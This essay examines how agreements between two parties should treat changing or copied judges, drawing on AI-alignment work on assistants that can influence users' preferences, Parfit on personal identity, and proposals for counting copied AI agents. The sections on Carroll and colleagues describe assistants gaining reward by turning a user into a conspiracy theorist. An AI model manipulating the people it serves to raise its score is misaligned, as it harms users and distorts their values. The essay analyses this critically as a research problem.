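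Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that bioethicists writing about informed consent similarly separate a patient's autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness produced. Their paper is mainly about how AI systems influence users. Kanwal and Tran want a person's values to develop coherently and on good information, with limits on manipulation, and in a way the person endorses on reflection.

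They also give reasons to expect that such a test will be hard to apply. People come to value an option more after choosing it. They favor a medical treatment more when its results are given as survival rates than when the same results are given as death rates. If B asks A's council about a farm where 95 of every 100 calves live, it may get a more favorable answer than if it describes the same farm as one where 5 of every 100 die. The council has not learned anything or been injured in either case, and B may not have meant to manipulate it. Many changes in what a party would say are like this, and the view does not settle these cases.

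### What reflection already covers

Because a judgment clause gives the named party the relevant information, the signing-time rule already takes account of anything A has since discovered about animal pain, and of any argument that would have persuaded the signatory. A can benefit from what it has learned without making its later self the reference version.

The 20 regions are disputed because the two versions of A still have different values after reflecting on the same information. A's values might have changed because it lived alongside animals for ten generations and came to care about them in a way that no lecture would have brought about. It might have adopted a new religion, or grown so rich that it could easily afford to be kind. Someone might also have deliberately influenced its values.

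How many changes the clause covers depends on how much reflection it allows. A clause limited to what the signatory would accept after a short explanation will exclude many respectable changes. Extending it to what the signatory would accept after decades of schooling will cover far more of them, but B will find it much harder to predict what it has promised. Drafters who worry about freezing A's values can therefore get part of what they want by allowing more reflection, without handing the decision to a later A.

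For the changes that reflection doesn't cover, somebody has to choose between the earlier evaluation and the later one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this choice for AI assistants, which developers usually train as if each person's preferences were fixed. The standard mathematical model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a score for each step. The system tries to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of the person's possible states of mind, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

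Carroll and colleagues write R_θ(s, a, s′) for the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next situation and state of mind will be s′ and θ′, so the system's actions can change how the person scores them. If one course of action is best by the scores of every state of mind the person could reach, the system should take it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and the model doesn't determine which state of mind's scores to use.

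In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the assistant then does nothing for a step he returns to his natural state. The outside situation never changes, so we can write his score as R(θ, a):

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

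Each Bob applies his scores to every step, including steps when he would be in the other state of mind. Natural Bob never wants to see the material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to recover.

Suppose the assistant goes by whatever Bob thinks at the time, maximizing the sum of R(θₜ, aₜ) over the steps t. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he scores the first exposure at −100, because he is still his natural self, and each later one at 100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Exposure therefore totals 0 against 20 for doing nothing over two steps, 100 against 30 over three, and 800 against 100 over ten. From three steps on, the assistant does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although the Bob it started with would have scored ten exposures at −1,000.

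Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then there is some length of time over which causing the change produces a higher score than not causing it.

A skeptic could deny that scores from two different Bobs belong in the same sum. If natural Bob really hates the prospect, perhaps he should score it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own score to win, natural Bob could lower his again, and the contest would never end. This is a fair reply to someone trying to save the method by adjusting the numbers, but it also suggests that the sum of 800 doesn't measure much, and that the example mainly shows that anyone able to change the judge has a reason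 to do so if the current judge's opinion settles everything.

### Judging by the earlier self

The assistant could instead use Bob's initial scores throughout and maximize the sum of R(θ₀, aₜ), where θ₀ is his state of mind at the start. If he starts out natural, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learned his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he recovers, it will try to convert him back, because his recovery is bad by his initial scores. Asking him again from time to time doesn't reliably help, since the influenced Bob will repeat that he wants more.

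Another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, shows a different fault. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life and score every further step of it at −10. An assistant that follows Derek's initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It ignores his later opinion, so it has no reason to change him for the sake of that opinion, but it changes him anyway because the life he initially wants most is one that changes him.

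*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates people paired with personal AI assistants in a changing environment. Assistants tied too firmly to fixed values slowed people's adaptation, so individuals and groups could get stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. The simulation is deliberately simple, with values as points in a continuous space, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

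The signing-time rule carries the same risk. If the signatory cared about horses and dogs but thought pigs didn't matter, and no amount of information would have changed its mind, the clause leaves pigs unprotected as long as the agreement lasts. A is better placed than Derek, though, because the agreement doesn't stop it from protecting pigs on its own land or paying B to protect them.

### Eight ways to choose an evaluation

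Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant might pursue when the person's evaluations can change. The objectives all differ in whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence can pay even over a single step, since earlier views count for nothing |
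| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early errors persist, and the person may end up in a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help him improve beyond that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how his mind would have developed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
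| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay, and the assistant is less useful |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach; each must do at least as well as without the assistant | A single objecting state of mind can block everything |

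Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a handful of invented examples, with scores chosen because they seemed plausible. The examples show that each objective can fail, which is all Carroll and colleagues claim for them, but not how often each would fail in practice.

Real-time reward corresponds to the current-version rule and initial reward to the signing-time rule. None of the eight corresponds to the endorsed-change rule. In this model, people can score a change in their state of mind only by scoring the actions that cause it. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people evaluate the changes directly could help identify which influence is legitimate.

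Another of their examples shows why the missing information matters. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she feels energized, is glad of the nudges, and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Her four scores are the same as Bob's, with tired Diana corresponding to natural Bob and energized Diana to influenced Bob. Yet many people who want the assistant to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch. No formula that uses only the scores can give both answers.

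So how the scores came about matters, as the view about learning and manipulation suggests. But the example is awkward for that view too, because the trainer also acts on Diana against her wishes. A defender could say that a nudge leaves her free to stay on the couch, whereas conspiracy theories work by deceiving Bob. That may be the right distinction, but perhaps we approve of the trainer because we approve of exercise, and then look for something in the process to justify our approval. A and B would face the same temptation, with B finding fault in any process that made A stricter and A's citizens admiring it.

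### From an assistant to an agreement

Carroll and colleagues model an assistant that serves one person, so applying their work to agreements is an extension. They think the model would adapt easily to a group whose collective preferences change, which covers an A made up of many people. But B is not A's assistant. B wants to use as many regions as it can and doesn't care how high A's scores are.

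The incentive to change the judge nevertheless carries over, and a longer agreement makes it stronger. Suppose each region earns B 1 unit of income a year, and a persuasion campaign costing B 200 units would make A more relaxed, so that it barred 5 regions instead of 10. B would gain 5 units a year and recover its costs after 40 years. Under a two-year lease the campaign would lose money. Over four centuries it would bring in 2,000 units, and the current-version rule would entitle B to all of them.

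The signing-time rule removes most of this incentive. But a more relaxed A can still release B from the promise, so B can benefit by influencing A's willingness to release it instead of A's interpretation of the promise. If the way a party changed matters, it should therefore matter for releases too. Nobody would give much weight to a release that A granted while its council was under the influence of drugs that B had supplied. A release that followed two centuries of B's films and novels is much harder to classify, because B may have sincerely believed the views in them and A's people may have enjoyed them.

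Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. They accept that this baseline can be hard to define even for an assistant. It barely exists for two neighboring powers, because trade, migration and quarrels would have changed both anyway.

The cautious objectives have a related problem. ParetoUD requires every version to do at least as well as it would if the assistant did nothing, but an agreement has no neutral equivalent of doing nothing. B gives up 10 regions if it may proceed unless all versions of A object, and 30 if it may proceed only where no version objects. Both rules require unanimity, and the 20 disputed regions go to whichever side the drafters favored when they set the default.

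### A change of mind or an unsteady judge

Before asking whether A's change was legitimate, we need to know that A has changed. A person asked the same moral question twice may give different answers for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by showing people pairs of hypothetical patients and asking which should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes, and time on the waiting list.

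Participants could take part in up to five sessions, at most three days apart, and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time. Answers varied more when the pair involved more trade-offs.

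Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the 404 participants at the median on the steadiness of their answers and, separately, of their models. Both were steady for 147 people and unsteady for 153. Another 49 had steady answers but unsteady models, and 55 had steady models but unsteady answers.

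The people with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. They might equally have been working out what they cared about, in which case their later choices would represent them better than their earlier ones. The 153 who were unsteady in both respects weighted the features very differently from session to session, either because they took each case on its own terms or because they weren't paying much attention. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from the choices alone, so they argue that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

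The study lasted about two weeks at most, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so it is weak evidence of how far values move over centuries. It does give A and B a reason to be careful in interpreting a small difference. Suppose A's council truly objects to B's plans for 10 of 60 regions but gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten. On average it will bar 14 regions, made up of 9 of the 10 it objects to and 5 of the 50 it doesn't. Random error makes A look stricter than it is because there are more regions the council could bar by mistake than permit by mistake. At an error rate of 20 percent, the top of the range in the kidney study, the council would bar 18.

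That would explain a rise from 10 to 14 or even 18, but not to 30. B could reasonably ask that the council judge each plan several times, perhaps with different members, and that the majority answer stand. Repetition would remove much of the random error, but it wouldn't help if the council has grown tired of the subject and bars anything with a fence, since it might then give the same answer every time. To detect this, B would want to see the council's reasons, though these are imperfect evidence too. When Keswani and colleagues asked some participants to rank the features by importance, the rankings differed from the weights that the models had inferred from their choices.

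### Approving each step, or the whole path

Even if the change is real and nobody tricked or injured A, the endorsed-change rule must specify which earlier version has to approve it. Suppose each version of A would accept a successor that bars up to 5 more regions than it does, but no more. The signatory bars 10 regions and accepts a successor that bars 15, which accepts one that bars 20, and so on up to 30. The version in charge approves each of the four steps, but the signatory would have rejected the versions that bar 20, 25 and 30.

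*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay from the online forum Less Wrong, sets up the same problem with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because, as a pacifist, he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. The person then offers him the same sum for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by 1 percent, which looks like a good deal. But if he takes it, he will be slightly less reluctant to kill when he considers the next pill.

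The judge's standard can also move for a more ordinary reason, which comes up in legal debates. According to *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, a total ban on handguns may look like a large step when there is no ban. Once small, cheap handguns are banned, a total handgun ban becomes the middle option between the existing ban and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, an A that bars 15 regions may see barring 20 as moderate. But the constant tolerance of 5 regions is an assumption of the example, and people can notice that they are sliding and stop. Another Volokh Conspiracy post, on voters who let small changes pass, describes the resulting slide as plausible but "far from a certain one."

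If approval of each step is enough, the reference version is the A that bars 30 regions, and B gives up as much as it would under the current-version rule. If the signatory must approve the whole path, the reference version can bar at most 15, and B gives up 5 more regions than under the signing-time rule. B therefore gives up 15 more regions under the first reading of the endorsed-change rule than under the second.

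Approving each step has two further defects. First, the outcome depends on how finely someone divides A's history. A drifted gradually, so its past could be cut into four versions or four hundred, and with enough versions almost any gradual change passes. Second, the rule can favor unexamined drift over reasoned change. An A that studied the matter intensely for ten years and moved straight from 10 to 30 would fail, because its predecessor would not accept a rise of 20, while an A that slid to 30 over centuries without anybody thinking about it would pass. This result should be hard to accept for anyone who thinks argument deserves more authority than drift.

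A compromise would require each version to have the approval of the two versions before it. With the same tolerance of 5, A's successive versions would bar at most 15, 15, 20, 20, 25, 25 and 30 regions, so A would reach 30 in seven steps instead of four. Consulting more predecessors would slow A further, but A would still reach 30 as long as the oldest judges keep dropping out.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2014) studies people whose preferences depend on what they have consumed before. He shows that sequences in which every step is an improvement by the preferences of the time never lead back to where they started if and only if preferences are adaptive, which means roughly that people come to favor what they are used to. Without that condition, a party could approve every step and end up where it began, so its approvals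 would not show which position was better. But even a guarantee against going in circles would not help B, who objects that A moved from 10 to 30 and never came back.

Requiring the signatory to approve the whole path avoids these problems but can bring back the one the endorsed-change rule was meant to solve. If the signatory approves only versions that agree with it to within 5 regions, A can hardly change its mind at all. The signatory might instead approve ways of changing. It could agree to accept whatever an elected assembly concluded after open debate, even a conclusion that would have shocked it, but nothing A came to believe under foreign occupation. The studious A might then bring all 30 regions with it. Parfit's young Russian would never have agreed to such terms, because he didn't trust his later self, however he came to change. But some parties would, and they could write the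 approved processes into the agreement, where B could read them before signing.

A could also average its versions instead of choosing one. Similarly, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew discusses a person deciding whether to adopt a child, which may change what he values, and argues that the person should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, including the self he would become. The five versions in the example bar 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 regions, an average of 20. But if A then stayed at 30 for five more versions, the average would rise to 25, so the values A held longest would gradually dominate. An average also gives a manipulated version the same weight as the others unless someone first decides to exclude it.

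B has a further reason to be wary of any rule that relies on approval by versions of A. When a version of A accepts a successor that bars 5 more regions, B loses the income from them and A loses nothing, so versions of A may be generous in what they approve. B would therefore probably insist on a limit as well as a list of approved processes, for instance that the clause can close at most 15 regions whatever A concludes. B would then know the worst case when setting its price. But an A that really had learned something would have to buy the other 15 regions from B.

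## Whose judgment counts when a party has been copied?

However far A drifts, there is only one A at any time, so it is clear whose present judgment to ask for. That changes if A divides into A1 and A2, each with a full set of the archives and half of the council. Suppose they agree about everything for a generation, but centuries later A1 would bar B from 10 regions and A2 would bar it from 30, including the same 10. The agreement still leaves the decision to "A". States have broken up in much this way, and the law on who takes over their treaties is a subject of its own, but the difficulty is easiest to see with a single person.

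### Why "the same person" cannot pick out an heir

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) borrows a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit considers three possibilities: the man did not survive, survived as one of the two, or survived as both.

It is hard to believe that he did not survive. People have survived losing half of their brains, so if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, we would say that he had survived. Parfit asks how transplanting both halves, "a double success", could be a failure. It is just as hard to believe that he survived as only one of the two resulting people, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make him one person rather than the other.

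The idea that he survived as both takes more argument to reject, since Parfit thinks that a mind can divide for a while. He imagines a man who can disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a mathematics exam, the man divides his mind to try a different method with each half, then reunites it and writes out the better answer. We would speak of one man throughout. But the two people who leave the surgery never reunite. They could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognize each other if they met. If we insisted that they were the original man, we would struggle to describe a duel in which one killed the other.

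Parfit therefore stops asking which of them is the original man. Identity can hold only one to one, but memory and character can pass from one person to two. Each of the two is related to the original man as a sole survivor would have been, and Parfit argues that this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles a person's lifespan as death. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run side by side.

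An arbitrator who reads "A" as "the party identical to A" has the same problem. If neither A1 nor A2 is A, nobody's judgment counts and B may use all 60 regions. If only one of them is A, the arbitrator's decision on the 20 disputed regions would be arbitrary. If both are A, the arbitrator still has to combine two conflicting judgments.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recommended that people who want an answer say that neither of the resulting people is the original. *Parfit on Division*, a critique of that argument, suggests that he preferred this answer and therefore wanted a strict uniqueness condition in his definition of identity, under which nobody survives as either branch. The critique calls this a "killer clause". In an agreement, it would let B escape every restriction by paying someone to copy A once, even if both copies objected.

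Another objection in the critique is that Parfit never argues against leaving the matter indeterminate, with no fact about which of the two the man became. A philosopher can reasonably accept that answer, but an arbitrator still has to decide whether B may build in the eleventh region.

Copies don't always have equal claims to be the original party, though. *Parfit on Division* uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of Nancy, who steps into a machine that scans her and builds a replica on Mars. Nancy's own body then walks out of the machine on Earth. We feel sure that the woman on Earth is Nancy, and we would still feel sure if the scan had given her mild amnesia, even though the replica would then have more of Nancy's memories. Similarly, if A stayed where it was and a distant colony copied its institutions, most people would say that the A that stayed was the party to the agreement.

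That is a sensible way to decide who holds the right, but the holder may not be the better judge of what the agreement meant. The forgetful Nancy on Earth may know less than her replica about what Nancy used to think. B might accept that the old A holds the claim and still learn more about what the signatory meant by asking the colony.

### Whether two parties signed

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis replied to Parfit and tried to keep the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. For Lewis, a person is a whole life made up of stages connected by memory and character. When a man divides, two such lives share every stage before the operation, as two highways can share a stretch of road before they part. On this view there were two persons all along, and we counted one because nothing yet distinguished them.

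If Lewis is right, A1 and A2 each signed the agreement, so they are more than A's heirs. The number of signatories then depends on what happens later. If A2 divides again next year, three parties signed on A's side centuries ago, and B could not have known how many it was dealing with. Lewis thinks that for everyday purposes we count persons who share their present stage as one, and by that count B was dealing with only one.

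*Parfit on Division* describes a simpler view, that the two were one person before the operation and are two people now. On that view, B made its promise to one party, and two parties now have the claim. Lewis would disagree about how many signed, but on either view A1 and A2 have equally good claims to be A today. Neither view gives a way to combine 10 and 30.

Both views also accept that there was only one mind at the signing. The signing-time rule therefore works as well after the division as before, because that mind would have barred 10 regions no matter how many copies now disagree with it. A and B need a rule about copies if they want later versions to have a say, or if the copies want to release B.

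### What the copies would decide together

The obvious option is a rule that combines the judgments of A1 and A2. As with successive versions of A, B gives up 10 regions if both must object, and 30 if either objection is enough. A majority vote doesn't settle the 20 disputed regions, because A1 and A2 split 1 to 1 on each of them and the outcome depends on how ties are broken. B gives up 10 regions if it may go ahead unless a majority objects, and 30 if it needs a majority in favor.

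B can argue that both should have to object, because it made one promise to one party, and a division it had no part in shouldn't make that promise more demanding. A2 can answer that an undivided A might have come to share A2's standard, in which case B would have faced 30 regions anyway. Nobody can check this, since the undivided A no longer exists.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make a comparison that supports A2's case for being heard at all. We hold a person responsible today for what she did decades ago. Several running copies of one artificial mind may resemble one another more closely than she resembles her younger self, so Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest that related copies may have shared rights and responsibilities. But if B accepts that A can still hold the claim centuries after signing, it has little ground for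 saying that A2 lost its part in the claim by dividing from A1 last month.

Sharing the claim doesn't mean that each copy should have one vote. Suppose A2 copies itself twice more, and the new copies agree with it. Three of the four copies of A would now bar 30 regions.

| Rule | Regions closed with A1 and A2 | Regions closed after A2 makes two more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy must object | 10 | 10 |
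| Any one copy's objection is enough | 30 | 30 |
| B may proceed unless a majority objects | 10 | 30 |
| B needs a majority in favor | 30 | 30 |

Under the third rule, A2 wins 3 to 1 and closes 20 more regions without persuading anyone. B also has a stake in the vote, because each region earned it 1 unit a year in the earlier example, so the 20 regions are worth 20 units a year. B could pay A1 to make two copies of itself, which would tie the vote at 3–3 and reopen the regions. A2 would then need only one more copy to win again. The two sides could continue until one ran out of money, so the result would depend on which side had more of it.

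Under the last rule in the table, a tie already closes the regions, so A2 didn't need its extra copies, and A1 would have to make three copies of itself to reopen them by 4 votes to 3. Under the first two rules, a hundred copies with the same opinion count for no more than one, but a single copy with a different opinion can decide the result. If any objection is enough, a faction in A can close all 60 regions by creating one copy that objects to all of them. If every copy must object, B can open all 60 by persuading somebody to create one copy that objects to nothing. A party might try something similar by altering itself, but altering a copy is safer for the party because the original keeps its own views.

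Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same danger in politics. They say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They add that a society might reduce the incentive to make illegal copies by limiting the copies' political power, even if the copies had the same moral status as other minds.

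A and B could agree that neither may copy itself without the other's consent, or they could change how votes count. B would struggle to police a ban on something A does inside its own borders, and a ban wouldn't affect copies that already exist. Changing how votes count is easier, because B needs to look at A's copies only when there is a dispute.

### One share for each branch

The agreement could give A one fixed share of the decision, however many copies of A there are. This protects anyone who votes alongside A. If the clause had named a council of A and its neighbors C and D, with one vote each, A's four copies would share one vote, and C and D could still outvote them.

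The copies would still have to divide A's vote among themselves. If every living copy got an equal share, each would have a quarter, and A2's side would win by three quarters to one quarter. To keep A2 from gaining votes by copying itself, its copies have to split the share A2 already had. A1 and A2 each got half of the vote when A divided, and A2's three copies now have a sixth each. Together they still have only half, so the objectors fall short of a majority and B gives up 10 regions, as it did before A2 copied itself.

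People who write wills face the same choice. A woman with one living son and three grandchildren by a son who has died can divide her estate equally among the four of them, or she can leave half to the living son and a sixth to each grandchild. Lawyers call the second division *per stirpes*, by branch.

In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), Nicolaus Tideman argued for a related condition on elections, that adding a near-duplicate of an existing candidate should not change whether a candidate other than those two wins. Suppose 60 of A's 100 delegates want a strict reading of "cruel" and 40 want a lenient one. Someone then proposes a second, almost identical strict reading, and each delegate votes for one reading. If the 60 split 31 to 29, the lenient reading wins with 40 votes, although most delegates prefer either strict reading to it. A voting method that meets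 Tideman's condition prevents this.

His duplicates are options on the ballot, whereas A2's are voters. In an ordinary election, a second voter who agrees with the first should make a difference, because she is a second person whose interests count. So someone could object that branch shares are unjust, because A2's three copies may be three societies full of people, and each has only a third as much say as A1.

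The objection is strong if the copies are voting on laws they will all live under, but much weaker if they are parties to an agreement with B. A ceded land once in exchange for a single promise, and B received nothing more when A was copied. If four heirs inherit a house from one owner, nobody thinks the neighbor must put up with four times as many complaints. Having more heirs is a reason for them to divide their claim into smaller shares.

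However, branch shares have an awkward drawback, which is that the same four parties can have different shares depending on when the divisions took place. If A had divided into four at the start, and three of the four had later come to bar 30 regions, those three would have had three quarters of the vote. This would be hard to exploit if the first copies were identical, since nobody could know which of them would turn strict, but easy if A designed them to differ.

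The agreement also has to cover what happens when a branch ends. If the other branches inherit its share, A2 gains from the end of A1, which is a dangerous incentive. If the share lapses but B still loses only when holders of more than half of the original shares object, A2 can never get its way. Unlike an ordinary voting rule, a judgment clause can avoid both problems because it depends on what a party would conclude. The arbitrator can estimate from A1's records what A1 would have concluded, so A1's half can still count after A1 is gone.

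Someone would also need a reliable record of who came from whom. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes an identity system for people and long-lived AI actors, in which an operator could record that events before and after a move to new machinery belong to the same registered actor. According to the paper, this record does not decide whether the actor's memory, model, policy and behavior still amount to "the same mind." Branch shares require only the family tree. The register's keeper could tell B that A2 divided from A1 in a certain year and has since copied itself twice, but not whether any of the four still thinks as the signatory did.

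### Releases after a division

The copies may also disagree about whether to release B from the agreement. Suppose B offers money for permission to go ahead in 4 of the 10 regions that A1 and A2 would both close. A1 accepts and A2 refuses. If either could release B on behalf of both, B would go to whichever copy asked for the least money, and after A2 had copied itself, B would have four copies to choose from.

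Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar problem with AI systems. If any single copy could sell the valuable intellectual property that all the copies contain, investors might have too little reason to pay for training, so Bostrom and Shulman think the law may need to restrict these sales. A similar restriction on A's copies would let each give up only its own claim. If A1 promised not to complain about the 4 regions, B would still owe the whole duty to A2.

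But then every copy has a veto, and A2 could sell its consent three times by copying itself. Branch shares help with this too, if they also determine how payment is divided. B would pay one price for A2's half, and A2's copies would split it. The copies would also need a rule for when two of them want to sell and the third does not.

### Counting agents by their goals

People can already make very cheap copies of AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could hold such agents liable when nobody can say how many were involved. They propose counting agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty, so the law has to treat them as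 two agents. If both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything Betty does, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

If A and B counted copies this way, A2 and its two copies would be one agent with one vote, since all three want the same thing. A2 would gain nothing by copying itself, and nobody would have to track which agent was copied from which. But A2 could get round the rule by making its copies want slightly different things, so that one cared most about pigs and another about horses. Observers may also be unable to tell whether copies want the same thing because, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

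Agents with the same goals can also judge differently. A1 and A2 may both want only that the animals in B's regions live decently, and they may be equally pleased whichever of them brings it about. They would then count as one agent under the test of Anna and Betty. But they can disagree about whether a particular way of keeping calves is cruel, and the arbitrator has to resolve that disagreement.

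Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. They don't expect courts to look inside the agents and count goals directly. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Whoever held its digital master key could act for it and issue narrower permissions to others. For example, one copy of an agent might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another only to read records. A new copy would get only the permissions and assets that the original chose to give it. The corporation would keep its property and commitments as agents inside it multiplied or disappeared, and anyone dealing with it would need to check only the key.

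This would answer B's question. If the clause named an A-corp, the holder of the key with authority over the clause would decide what the A-corp's judgment was. B would give up 10 regions if A1 held that key and 30 if A2 held it. Copies without the key would have no vote, so A2 could not change the result by making twenty copies of itself.

The drawback is that B's duty then depends on who holds the key. Under the proposal, a keyholder who gives an agent broad permissions has no legal recourse if the agent misuses them, because the law recognizes only actions that carry the corporation's certificate. That is tolerable for a payment, which comes out of the corporation's own funds. It is harder to accept for a judgment clause, where an agent that got the key by mistake could triple the number of closed regions.

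Arbel and colleagues expect two pressures to keep an A-corp's goals steady. A keyholder has good reason to share power only with agents whose goals match its own, since others would waste the corporation's resources. And A-corps that share power carelessly will run out of money and disappear. This reasoning is based on how ordinary firms behave, and it may well be right about decisions that use the corporation's own resources. But when A judges what counts as cruelty, B bears the loss. A keyholder that closes 20 more regions loses none of A's assets, so neither pressure would do much to keep the standard from drifting. The corporation's reputation might, because an A-corp that stretched the meaning of its clauses would get worse terms in its next deal.

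### Naming a successor

Engineers who want an AI agent to survive a change of computer or model have to prevent the old and new versions from both carrying on. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe an agent as a combination of an identity record, a memory and a body of code that can move between models and machines. If someone copies all three to two servers, both copies will have the same name and memories and will give the same answers about who they are. Zhao and Zhao say that copying the memory does not copy the authority to continue, and that only the copy with that authority may act as the agent's sole continuation.

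Zhao and Zhao's procedure stops the old version before creating the new one. The system stops accepting new work and advances a counter, so that cooperating programs reject anything sent under the old number. It then saves the agent's state, checks it, and installs it in the new place, where the agent resumes under a new number. They tested this by moving an agent from one system, Codex, to another, Muse, and back. After one qualifying run, five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs in which nothing moved. In a further run, they killed a program partway through, and another program finished the task. Across all seven round trips, the retired version refused to continue after each of the 14 transfers.

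The tasks were simple arithmetic, and an operator supervised every run. The protection also works only among programs that respect the counter. A stray copy with its own working passwords could ignore it, and Zhao and Zhao say that stopping that copy would require an outside authority or cancelling its passwords.

In an agreement this would mean naming an heir. When A divided, it would declare that A1 continued as the party to the agreement and that A2 was a new party with no rights under it. B would then give up 10 regions, whatever A2 or its copies did. This is simpler than a vote, and B can predict the result as well as it can predict A1.

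If A could choose its heir at the moment of division, it could make several copies with different standards and appoint the strictest. B should therefore insist on settling the method of choice at signing. For instance, the heir could be whichever copy keeps the original seat of government, with another copy next in line if that one fails. Alternatively, A and B could choose the judge together. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two powers that distrust each other might jointly build a "treaty bot", an artificial mind that applies an agreement whose terms call for subjective judgment. Both sides would have to be able to inspect it, and the arrangement would fail if one side could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find.

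Designating an heir does less for the people on the other branch. A2's citizens descend from the signatory as directly as A1's do, and they may care more about the animals. If they lose their say because of a document their ancestors signed, they could fairly ask for something in return, such as a larger share of the other assets.

Zhao and Zhao leave open what to do when several copies have authority at once. They distinguish replication, in which copies run side by side from the same saved state, from forking, in which a copy becomes a separate agent with its own identity and private memory. A1 and A2 began as replicas and ended as something more like forks, and no one could name the year that happened. While they still agreed, it made no difference which of them answered B's questions. If the drafters wait until the copies disagree to decide which one has authority, each branch will already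 know which choice favors it.

### The same copy under three sets of rules

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a close look at how A was copied would reveal who has the right to speak for A. Gurney and Morstatter simulated a small market in which 16 providers planned routes for 8 customers. They made one exact copy of each provider's planning skill, and the customers posted 64 paid tasks that competed for 4 computing slots. They then ran the market under three sets of rules about what a copy is.

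Under the first, each copy was a new, independent supplier that owned its skill, did its own work and collected its own pay. Under the second, copying created no new participant. The original provider owned the copy and licensed it, and a program without an account did each task and then ended. Under the third, each copy was a successor in its provider's lineage and inherited the provider's standing commitment but not its money. Each task created one duty for the whole lineage, and whichever member did the work was paid and discharged the duty for all.

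The work was identical in all three runs, down to the routes and completion times of all 64 tasks, but the participants differed. The first set of rules had 40 participants. The second had 24, plus 64 short-lived programs that never held an account. The third had 40, including 16 successors that shared duties with their lineages. So someone who watched only the work could not have told who owned what or who owed what to whom. The simulation shows little beyond that. Every task succeeded and the providers started with no money, so the runs never tested what happens when a shared duty fails. Gurney and Morstatter say the runs don't bear on efficiency or incentives.

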